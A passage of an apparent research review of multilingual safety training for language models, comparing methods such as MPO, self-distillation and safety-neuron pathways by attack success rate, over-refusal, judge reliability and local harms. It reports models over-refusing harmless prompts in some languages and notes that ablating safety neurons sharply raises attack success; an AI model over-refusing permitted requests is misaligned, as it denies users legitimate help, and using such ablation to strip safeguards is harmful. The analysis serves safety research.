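| After SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 92.7 | 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 79.4 | 63.3 |
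| After SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 92.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, before | 2.3 | 23.2 | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 13.5 | 83.5 | 72.8 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.3 | 6.0 | 92.7 | 72.4 |

For Llama and both Apertus models, the full training greatly improved the balance between the two errors. Olmo mostly exchanged one error for the other, as its ASR fell by 18.6 points but its over-refusal rose by 17.1. Separation weights the two errors equally, which is arbitrary, so a developer who worries more about answering harmful requests than about refusing harmless ones may still prefer the trained Olmo.

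SFT raised over-refusal in three of the four models, even though its data contained more answers to harmless requests than refusals. DPO then lowered over-refusal in all four, with little change in attack success rate. The DPO preference pairs that directly penalised needless refusals seem to have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of further training.

### Over-refusal by language

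The averages do not show the large differences between languages. The next table gives over-refusal rates, in per cent, for some of the languages before and after the full training. Urdu was not in the training data.

| Language | Olmo: before | Olmo: after | Llama: before | Llama: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.3 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Vietnamese | 7.3 | 21.9 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Swahili | 0.3 | 45.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
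| Estonian | 0.4 | 43.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Bengali | 0.2 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| Urdu | 1.2 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Amharic | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

After training, Olmo refused almost half of the harmless prompts in Swahili but showed no change in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed the problem. Llama's average over-refusal rate hardly changed, but the rate rose sharply in Bengali and Urdu and fell sharply in Vietnamese. Low over-refusal can also coincide with weaker safety. Olmo refused no harmless prompts in Amharic after training, but its ASR there rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Some figures for single languages are based on fewer than 30 scored answers, so small differences mean little.

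In the 16 languages not used in training, Llama's attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, compared with 2.0% in the trained languages, and Olmo's fell from 15.1% to 3.3%. Over-refusal was higher in the unseen languages than in the trained ones for Llama (6.8% against 4.8%) but lower for Olmo (14.1% against 22.1%). These over-refusal rates are averages of the paper's figures for each language.

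### How much of the over-refusal is real

The over-refusal figures may be too high. In one study, safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some requests labelled harmless read as dangerous or could be dangerous in the wrong context, so refusing them may be reasonable. The increases in over-refusal are stronger evidence than the rates themselves, because each model answered the same prompts before and after training.

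When a second AI judge reviewed a sample of answers from Llama and Apertus-8B and counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared. Many of the answers previously counted as refusals had hedged or given partial help. That is a smaller problem than outright refusal, but it is the kind of loss that Yoon and colleagues found in released models.

The MSafeTemp figures could also be too optimistic, because the same process produced the test twins and the training twins. On OR-Bench, an outside test in English, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% after the full training. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts are actually harmful, so a model should refuse some of them, but some of Llama's new refusals may have been of harmless prompts. Apertus-8B improved on the same test, with its refusal rate falling from 82.6% to 34.6%.

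### The loss in mathematics

All four models got worse at mathematics, and Llama lost 15.5 points on GSM8K. DPO recovered very little of these losses. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of the general instruction data, which made up almost three quarters of the SFT mixture, so refusal training may not be the main cause.

Runs that started from base models, before any chat training, give this explanation some support. Apertus-v1.5 scored 67.6% before SFT, 66.8% after SFT on the safety data alone, and 58.0% after SFT on the full mixture. Olmo's score rose from 75.4% to 80.8% with the safety data alone. The older Apertus lost about five points either way, so the explanation doesn't cover every model. Adding ordinary instructions is a common way to preserve a model's abilities, but it can reduce them if the new data is worse than the model's earlier training data.

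### Adding harmless prompts to MPO, MLC and self-distillation

The experiments on MPO by Zhao and colleagues, the experiments on MLC, and the main experiments in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* do not test for over-refusal.

*Who Bridges Safety?* tested its method on XSTest and a set of multilingual general tasks, and found that refusal rates stayed close to those of the original model.

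MPO's retention term covers only the harmful prompts in the training set, so it cannot replace harmless training data. A developer could add pairs with a harmless prompt and a helpful preferred answer. The loss would then copy the strength of the model's English preference for helping, as it already does for refusing.

The equivalent change for MLC would be to add harmless English prompts with helpful answers to the ordinary loss, and to add translations of those prompts to the consistency term. This would also penalise the collapse in which a model represents all Swahili prompts as harmful, because its representations of the harmless ones would have to match those of their English versions.

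Self-distillation needs the smallest change to reduce refusals of harmless requests. The teacher is already instructed to answer safe requests helpfully, but the training prompts are harmful, so the student is rarely trained on helpful answers. Adding translated harmless prompts would fix this. Because the teacher generates the answers, no one would have to write them.

The published main experiments on the three methods don't test any of these changes. A first check of MPO in its existing form would take little work, because the MSafeTemp twins and a public copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained with MPO are both available.

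## How the methods compare and what the tests measure

The methods differ most in the data they need from the target languages and in what they try to make the same across languages.

| Method | Training data in the target languages | What it matches across languages | Models tested | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on RefusEU | Preference pairs written in each language | Nothing | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 12, all European |
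| SFT and DPO on MSafeTemp | Harmful and harmless prompts with answers | Nothing | Four chat models of 7B to 8B | 60 |
| MPO | Translated preference pairs | Reward gap | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Aya | 7 |
| CRPO | Translated preference pairs | Nothing; ranks answers in two languages together | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B (not for safety) | 6 |
| MLC | Translated prompts | Internal representation of the prompt | Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 15 |
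| LASA | None | Nothing; uses a layer that already agrees | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 models | Several, including Swahili |
| MSD | Translated prompts | Next-token probabilities | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 10 |
| Shared safety pathways | Translated prompts with refusals | Nothing; trains the same neurons for every language | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | 12 |

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* used GPT-4o to write training answers for the older methods, at an estimated cost of $1,200 for preference pairs or $650 for safe answers alone. The paper's own method, MSD, needed neither. Both costs are trivial for a company that trains language models, so the quality of answers in languages such as Swahili is a bigger obstacle than their price.

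### MPO in other researchers' tests

Older methods get the most independent testing because researchers usually test new methods against them. MPO beat all nine alternatives on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in the original experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The next table gives average attack success rates (ASR) over ten languages, in per cent, from the MSD team's comparison of MPO with ten other existing methods. The best rival is the best of those ten, which do not include MSD. One of them, rDPO, is a version of DPO designed to tolerate swapped preference pairs.

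| Model and test | Before | MPO | Best rival | MPO's rank out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MultiJail | 22.0 | 19.7 | 11.2 (SDRRL) | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.9 | 21.7 | 14.3 (SDRRL) | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | 21.2 | 11.8 | 6.1 (rDPO) | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 (KTO) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | 20.3 | 14.9 | 12.4 (KTO) | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.7 | 12.1 | 12.9 (KTO) | 1 |
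| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 21.7 | 12.4 | 14.2 (SDRRL) | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 (SDRRL) | 1 |

MPO came first in half of these tests and seventh or eighth in the other half. In the LASA experiments, it also did worse than DPO for Llama 3.1 on MultiJail in Swahili (28% against 19%).

On MultiJail, seven methods gave Llama 3 a lower ASR than MPO did, including SFT (8.5%) and DPO (8.4%), but all seven damaged the model's general knowledge. The result is therefore less unfavourable to MPO than the ASRs alone imply. Llama 3 scored 48.2% on the MMMLU exam before training and 47.9% after MPO. The best of the seven left it at 42.3%, and rDPO left it at 22.9%. In Swahili, rDPO cut the score from 36.4% to 3.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and few developers would accept that loss in exchange for a lower ASR.

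### Why the results differ

The Llama 3 figures don't support one possible explanation, that the MSD team trained on only four of the ten test languages while Zhao and colleagues trained on every language they tested. MPO cut the average ASR on MultiJail from 28.9% to 12.1% in the six languages without training data, but raised it from 9.7% to 11.5% in the four training languages.

The training answers are a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues used the model's own English refusals, which probably enlarged the English reward gap. The MSD team used refusals by GPT-4o. If the model assigns those a lower probability, the English gap is smaller, and MPO has a lower target. MPO's loss also reduces any gap already above its target, which could explain why the training languages got worse.

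Bu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They trained MPO on safe answers written by another model, Alpaca3-8B. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to their PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that were safe.

| Language | Before | After MPO |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 81.1 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 81.7 |
| Russian | 93.3 | 82.2 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 77.2 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 70.6 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 42.8 |
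| Swahili | 6.1 | 4.4 |

The safest languages became less safe and most of the others improved, as one would expect if the target was in between. For Gemma 2, the average over ten languages fell from 81.8% to 79.0%. Bu and colleagues note that differences in data quality may have made the older methods look weaker than in their original papers.

Neither team reports the English reward gap on its training data, so this explanation remains a guess, and one experiment is evidence against it. When the MSD team replaced GPT-4o's answers with answers by Qwen3-32B, whose wording should be closer to Qwen3-8B's own, the ASR of Qwen3-8B after MPO rose from 9.1% to 13.0%. DPO's ASR rose less, from 18.9% to 21.3%. MPO works well even with bad translations, but it seems quite sensitive to which model wrote the answers.

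Training settings may matter too. Zhao and colleagues got the best results for every method with batches of 8 examples and never used a learning rate above 0.000001. The MSD team tried only batches of 16 and 32, and learning rates up to 20 times as high. The higher learning rates could have made models trained with the rival methods safer while destroying more of their knowledge.

### One model and three sets of results

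All three teams tested MPO with Qwen2.5 7B on the same 315 Swahili prompts from MultiJail, but they reported very different attack success rates.

| Experiment | Before | After MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 98.1 | 92.4 |
| MSD team | 99.0 | 56.5 |
| Bu and colleagues | 30.8 | 0.3 |

The last row also seems to contradict Bu and colleagues' other test, in which only 4.4% of the same model's Swahili answers were safe. An ASR of 0.3% is one prompt out of 315.

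Differences in scoring probably explain the contradiction. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 10, and nonsense is likely to score badly. On MultiJail, nonsense gets its own label, "invalid". The other two teams count invalid answers as successful attacks. Bu and colleagues don't say whether they do, but they appear not to, which would explain why their untrained model starts at 31% instead of 98% or 99%.

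If that is right, MPO almost eliminated harmful answers in Swahili but left a model that mostly writes nonsense. Both of Bu and colleagues' figures would then be accurate, but readers would need both to judge the result.

The difference between 92.4% and 56.5% is harder to explain because the MSD team's training data contained no Swahili. The model may have learned to refuse Swahili prompts in English. Under its instructions, the judge could label those refusals as safe.

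### Counting only unsafe answers

The MSD paper reports that after off-policy MSD, Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 63.8% on MultiJail in Swahili, of which 57.1 points were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones.

In one example, a user asks in Swahili how much to charge men for sex with the user's 18-year-old daughter. The untrained model reasons in English that the question is about money for a wedding, then keeps repeating a few Swahili words. After MSD, the model correctly identifies the request and reasons that it may be illegal, but its Swahili answer is still incoherent. MSD clearly improved the model's judgement, but the ASR doesn't reflect this.

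The next table shows the MultiJail averages recalculated with only unsafe answers counted as failures in Swahili. The MSD team reports that invalid answers are negligible in the other languages, so those figures are unchanged. No breakdown exists for the older methods, so the table gives a range for them. The low end assumes that none of their Swahili failures were unsafe, and the high end assumes that all were.

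| Method | Qwen2.5: all failures | Qwen2.5: unsafe only | Qwen3: all failures | Qwen3: unsafe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.1 | 4.4 to 14.1 | 19.5 | 10.0 to 19.5 |
| KTO | 12.4 | 2.7 to 12.4 | 18.7 | 9.1 to 18.7 |
| MPO | 14.9 | 9.2 to 14.9 | 12.4 | 5.2 to 12.4 |
| Off-policy MSD | 10.4 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| On-policy MSD | 5.9 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 3.9 |

Both versions of MSD still beat MPO on both models under the assumption most favourable to MPO. The order of the two versions reverses on Qwen3, but their scores were almost equal before. On Qwen2.5, off-policy MSD is no longer certain to beat DPO or KTO. KTO would also beat on-policy MSD if fewer than 4.4% of KTO's Swahili answers were unsafe. That seems unlikely, since Bu and colleagues' DPO model still had an ASR of 25% in Swahili on what appears to be the unsafe-only measure.

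Swahili also accounts for some of MPO's best results. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, MPO has the lowest average of the eleven older methods for Qwen2.5, at 12.1%. Without Swahili, its average is 7.7%, more than twice KTO's 3.5%. Excluding Swahili also removes MPO's lead on Llama 3 (3.6% against 1.7%), where invalid answers are rare, but not its lead on Qwen3. In these experiments, MPO was often good at improving the worst language and mediocre elsewhere. A developer might still prefer that to a method that does well elsewhere but improves the worst language less.

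Studies should report the shares of safe, unsafe and invalid answers separately rather than leave invalid answers out. Invalid answers give attackers little help, but they are also useless to other users, and a model that writes nonsense in Swahili now may give harmful help once its Swahili improves. The judge already assigns these labels, so separate reporting needs no new annotation.

### The reliability of model judges

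GPT-4o is the judge in all these experiments. To test whether the choice of judge affected the results, the MSD team had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, judge the same answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The table shows Llama 3's average ASR (%) under each judge.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 12.2 | 15.3 |
| KTO | 5.1 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| rDPO | 6.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
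| MPO | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Off-policy MSD | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| On-policy MSD | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

MPO beats rDPO when GPT-4o is the judge but loses to it under the other two judges. On Qwen3, MPO's tiny lead over SDRRL similarly disappears when the judge changes. The paper's main text describes the rankings as consistent across judges, but an appendix correctly says they are not identical. MSD's large improvement over the untrained model does hold across judges.

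The team also compared the judges answer by answer, with unsafe and invalid merged into one category. All three agreed on 85% of 280,000 answers and split two to one on another 13%. Many differences between methods are only a few percentage points, so this much disagreement can easily change a ranking.

The human check of GPT-4o's labels is weaker evidence than the agreement rate suggests. Five annotators reviewed 1,956 answers from the MSD models and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. But GPT-4o had labelled about 94% of those answers as safe, so a judge that called everything safe would have agreed with it almost as often. The annotators also read Google's English translations instead of the original answers, and translation can turn broken Swahili into passable English or lose the detail that made an answer dangerous.

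Zhao and colleagues have the same problem, because GPT-4o translates every answer into English before judging it. They argue that GPT-4o is reliable in Swahili and Bengali because OpenAI's documentation emphasises support for such languages. That is weak evidence, and Bu and colleagues also rely on GPT-4o for Pashto and Kurdish. A much better test would be to have native speakers label a sample of the original answers that includes plenty of unsafe and invalid ones.

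### Translated test sets

Native speakers checked the MultiJail prompts, but GPT-4o translated both PKU-SafeRLHF test sets. In the MSD experiments, GPT-4o translated one of the tests, wrote the training answers for most of the older methods and judged the results. If it gets the meaning of a Pashto or Javanese expression wrong, it may make the same mistake in all three roles, and there would be no disagreement between them to reveal it.

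The MSD team checked the English originals. It kept only prompts for which both answers in the original data set were seriously unsafe, then drew 500 at random. GPT-5.5 labelled 481 of them harmful, 15 ambiguous and 4 harmless. This check did not cover the translations. If a prompt loses its harmful meaning in Swahili, a helpful answer is harmless and the model looks safer than it is. If the translation is unintelligible, the answer will probably be invalid and the model looks worse. Even good translations would leave out requests that arise only in a particular culture.

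The tests are also small. With 315 prompts, an ASR of 10% in one language has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Averages over ten languages are more precise, but they don't provide ten times as much information because every language uses the same prompts.

### The size of the models

Almost all the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest testing MPO at 32 and 72 billion parameters. These papers include no tests at that scale of methods that match something across languages.

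Model size can change which method is best, as it did when the RefusEU experiments compared balanced and English-only data. Larger models tend to write better Swahili, so invalid answers should become rarer and the scoring problem less important. But a model that understands Swahili well can give more dangerous help in it.

### Training only the parts that handle safety

Some researchers keep an ordinary loss and choose which parameters it may change. *Who Bridges Safety?*, from August 2026, looks for "safety pathways", which are chains of neurons that help a model refuse. The method has three steps:

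1. Score each neuron by how much it contributes to refusals of harmful requests, and again by how much it contributes to answers to ordinary ones. Keep the neurons in the top 3% of their layer on the first score but not on the second.
2. Link two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests in particular, or if changing the first has a clear effect on the second.
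3. Train only the parameters attached to the linked neurons for English, using SFT on English refusals and their translations.

The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each parameter that may change. Multiplying by $m$ freezes more than 99% of the model. The idea is that English and Swahili share some of these neurons, so strengthening them for English also helps Swahili.

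The neurons seem to matter for safety. Replacing their activations with the average values for ordinary requests raised Qwen3-8B's ASR on AdvBench-X in languages other than English from 32.5% to 82.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways barely changed it.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues published an earlier method in February 2026. It targets individual safety neurons that languages share, without linking them into pathways. The table compares the two methods with MPO by average ASR (in per cent) over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

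| Method | Gemma 2: MultiJail | Gemma 2: AdvBench-X | Llama 3.1: MultiJail | Llama 3.1: AdvBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.8 | 34.9 | 24.4 |
| MPO | 7.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Shared safety neurons | 3.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Shared safety pathways | 2.3 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The team probably copied its MPO figures from Zhao and colleagues rather than testing MPO again, since the figures for each language match to the last digit, as do those for the untrained models. The comparison is fair only if both teams measured ASR in the same way, and there are signs that they didn't. On MultiJail in Bengali, the untrained Gemma 2 has an ASR of 20.3% in this comparison but 13.0% in another experiment in the same paper. More lenient scoring could therefore explain some of the advantage over MPO, but probably not all of it, because ASR in Bengali fell to 7.3% in that other experiment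 even without Bengali training data.

It's also unclear how much the pathways contribute. The researchers tried LoRA, a standard technique that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. On MultiJail, LoRA did as well as the pathways for Gemma 2 (2.5% each) and slightly worse for Llama 3.1 (5.9% against 5.0%). The pathways had a large advantage only for Qwen3-8B, at 8.3% against LoRA's 24.9%. However, the Qwen3 figures are hard to trust. The untrained model's average is 28.1% in one table and 15.2% in another, supposedly because the tables cover different languages, yet the trained model's average is 8.29% in both. Qwen3's refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest also rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while those of the other two models fell.

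Sparse weight editing, which Liang, Wang and Wang proposed in February 2026, changes a small number of a model's weights without any training. None of the four papers compared here tests it against MPO. The MSD team did test another method that needs no training, PolyRefuse, which pushes a model's activations along a refusal direction shared by many languages. On MultiJail, PolyRefuse slightly raised the ASR of three of the four models compared with no defence, while MPO lowered the ASR of all four. The team warns that the success of such methods depends on the setting, so sparse weight editing needs its own test on the same prompts and with the same judge.

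## Local harms and English as the standard of safety

Most of the cross-lingual objectives, including MPO and self-distillation, treat a model's English behaviour as correct and copy it into other languages. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety guidelines are "universal principles" that users everywhere must follow, and they cite the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They say they don't want to impose any culture's ethics on others, and they leave differences in cultural values to future work. Another reason to copy English behaviour is that a model's safety signal is usually strongest in English.

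A company's policy applies the same rules to all its users, but this doesn't show that all cultures agree with them. Still, the argument works well for many requests in the standard tests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous in any language.

The argument is weaker when recognising the harm takes local knowledge. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) give the example of a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, shouldn't be educated. A universal rule against demeaning ethnic groups covers this prompt, but a model that has never learned who the Badjao are may not apply it. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar problem in Hausa, where Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. If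 the model also lacks information about such a product in English, there is no correct English answer to copy.

Some critics also reject a single standard. The Hausa study by Lemofouet and colleagues cites Sorensen and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that the usual preference training merges many people's preferences into one cultural preference. For its own data set, the Hausa team dropped four of the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF (copyright, privacy violation, white-collar crime and animal abuse) because it considered them irrelevant to Hausa speakers. This choice is debatable, since a leak of private information can hurt a Hausa speaker as much as anyone else, and local experts can also get the standard wrong.

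### Training on global and local harms

Aakanksha and colleagues tested whether safety training on "global" harms carries over to "local" harms, and vice versa. A global harm is one that people across the world recognise as harmful, while a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label each one as global or local. About a third of the prompts were local, with shares of 49% in Filipino, 19% in Arabic and 42% in English, so English has many local harms too.

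For training, the team took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a model write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The team then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six languages, on about 15% safety data and 85% general data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the native speakers' prompts, as judged by GPT-4. The figures for the untrained model are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

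| Safety data | Local harms: SFT | Local harms: SFT, then DPO | Global harms: SFT | Global harms: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26 | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Global only | 11.4 | 10.7 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 10.9 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.5 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts, which supports the universal view. But with DPO, training on local harms alone gave the best results on both kinds of prompt, and adding global examples made the model worse. If this result holds up, native prompts are worth collecting even for a developer who cares only about global harms.

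With both kinds of safety data, harmful answers to French prompts fell overall but rose for local harms. The training prompts were variations on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, so the model may do worse on local harms that the prompt writers didn't think of.

The choice of judge is a bigger concern. Native speakers rated a sample of the answers and found far more harm than GPT-4 did.

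| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful according to native speakers (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 79.7 |

The paper describes this agreement as high. However, a judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed with the native speakers on 74.4% of the SFT model's answers. GPT-4 and the native speakers ranked the three models in the same order, so the benefit of training is probably real. The comparison between local and global harms is less certain because GPT-4 may miss local harms more often, as Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge.

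### Localised prompts and refusal inside the model

Later researchers have mostly built localised data sets. Two of these, LoDNA and MSafeTemp, adapt English lists of harmful requests to other cultures, so they test local wording and names but not harms missing from the English lists.

Oppong and colleagues used the LoDNA data set for their measurements of the English refusal direction. Besides the literal translations, it has versions that native speakers rewrote to sound natural in their own culture while keeping the harmful intent. The next table compares the percentages retained for these localised prompts with the earlier figures for the literal ones.

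| Language | Mistral: literal | Mistral: localised | Llama: literal | Llama: localised | Qwen2.5: literal | Qwen2.5: localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | 1.9 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −3.7 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | −7.7 | 27.3 | 27.7 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Localising the prompts weakened the signal in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three points, whereas translation alone had already removed at least 70. In these models, language is a much bigger obstacle than cultural framing, so a method that connected Swahili to English would probably help with most localised prompts too.

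Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or *Samahani*. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones, so localising again made almost no difference. A model can also refuse in other words or produce nonsense, so these low rates don't mean that the models complied 99% of the time. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its evidence is correlational.

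### Local names in MSafeTemp

MSafeTemp's localised prompts come from the same templates as its translated ones. A model wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing relevant groups, organisations, events and institutions, and the pipeline inserted these into the template slots where they fit. In a small study, native or fluent speakers rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over the languages that have both translated and localised prompts.

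| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

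Localised prompts were usually less successful, possibly because naming a real extremist group makes the harm more obvious than a generic phrase does. Exceptions included Apertus-8B on HarmBench and the smaller Olmo-3-7B, for which the success rate rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

Neuwinger and colleagues argue that localised prompts are still valuable because they succeed on different requests from generic ones. In tests on Apertus-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B in twelve languages, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either generic or local entities succeeded with both. About 45% of the rest, or roughly a quarter of all successful requests, succeeded only with local entities.

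This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparison has no control. Success often varies between generic fillings too, so a second generic set would also have revealed new failures. If the two sets were equally effective, each would account for about half of the failures that occurred with only one set, and 45% is close to that. Local entities are clearly useful for finding failures, but the experiment doesn't show that they are more useful than other new entities.

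Fine-tuning on MSafeTemp cut Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on localised HarmBench prompts from 13.1% to 0.9%. The rate on translated prompts fell by a similar amount, so this doesn't show that the localised part of the data was responsible.

### Whether English has an answer to copy

The best evidence on this comes from *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). Grok 3 wrote country-specific scenarios for ten African languages, with two safe and two unsafe prompts per scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and reviewed the translations. The study then compared how models handled the prompts in English and in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100.

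| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Cultural understanding, African languages | Cultural understanding, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 43.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 32.8 | 78.3 |

Every model in the table handled African situations better in English than in the local languages. Llama 3.1 8B, which many experiments on cross-lingual objectives use, scored more than twice as high for safety in English. Much of that gap comes from its poor command of the local languages, in which its answers scored only 8.4 for linguistic quality. But some of its English behaviour is still worth copying, even for prompts about Nigeria or Ethiopia.

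However, the test probably overstates how safe models are in English. An American model wrote the scenarios in English, so they are likely to cover what such models already know about Africa. Prompts that native speakers write from scratch could expose larger gaps. Even on these prompts, Llama's English safety score was only 76.

### The shortage of native data

Training on local harms requires data that few languages have. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 20 data sets covering Hausa, Swahili or French, treating each language in a data set as a separate "slice". Five of the seven Hausa slices and five of the ten Swahili slices consist mainly of native material, compared with three of the eight French slices.

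Hausa has five native slices, but their contents are limited. Three label hate or offensive speech, though the owners of one never released it. The fourth labels only sentiment, and the fifth has just 14 test prompts. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native data on self-harm or sexual content. Nearly all the native data in both languages comes from Twitter, now X.

Labelled tweets can train a hate speech classifier, but they don't supply the preference pairs that DPO and MPO need. Counting examples can also mislead. One Swahili set of 101,014 items combines three collections that were already in the audit. The largest training set, with 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, includes French but neither Hausa nor Swahili.

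AfriGuard, which appeared after the audit, adds roughly 950 training prompts with answers in each of its ten languages. After SFT on this data, Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, more often gave a proper refusal where it had previously failed to help only because its answers were muddled. The team did not compare this with training on ordinary translated safety data, so the benefit of the local content is unknown.

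Classifiers provide some evidence that local content matters. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that CultureGuard, which was trained on culturally adapted data in nine languages, beat models trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, got worse when its developers added simple translations to the training data.

### Adding local harms to the objective

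One option is to train on native preference pairs alongside the transferred signal. Another is to copy English behaviour only for harms that cultures share. Both fit into one loss, shown here with MPO's penalty and $\beta = 1$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \Big( L_{\text{DPO}}(N_t) + \lambda \sum_{x \in P} s(x)\,\big[RG^{t}_\theta(x) - RG^{a}_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]^2 \Big)$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of native pairs in language $t$, and $P$ is the set of prompts with English versions. The weight $s(x)$ is between 0 and 1, and could be the share of annotators from different cultures who consider the request harmful. If $s(x) = 1$ for every prompt, the objective is MPO's main term plus DPO on native pairs. If $s(x) = 0$ for a prompt, the objective does not use the model's English preference for that prompt.

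The table shows the effect on MPO's weights in an invented example for Filipino. As before, a negative weight raises the reward gap.

| Request | English gap | Filipino gap | MPO weight | $s(x)$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Insult to a world religion | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.32 |
| Question demeaning the Badjao | −0.1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.1 | +0.04 |

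In the last row, ordinary MPO would copy an unsafe English preference. The new weight almost removes that effect, and a native pair on the same subject could then raise the gap.

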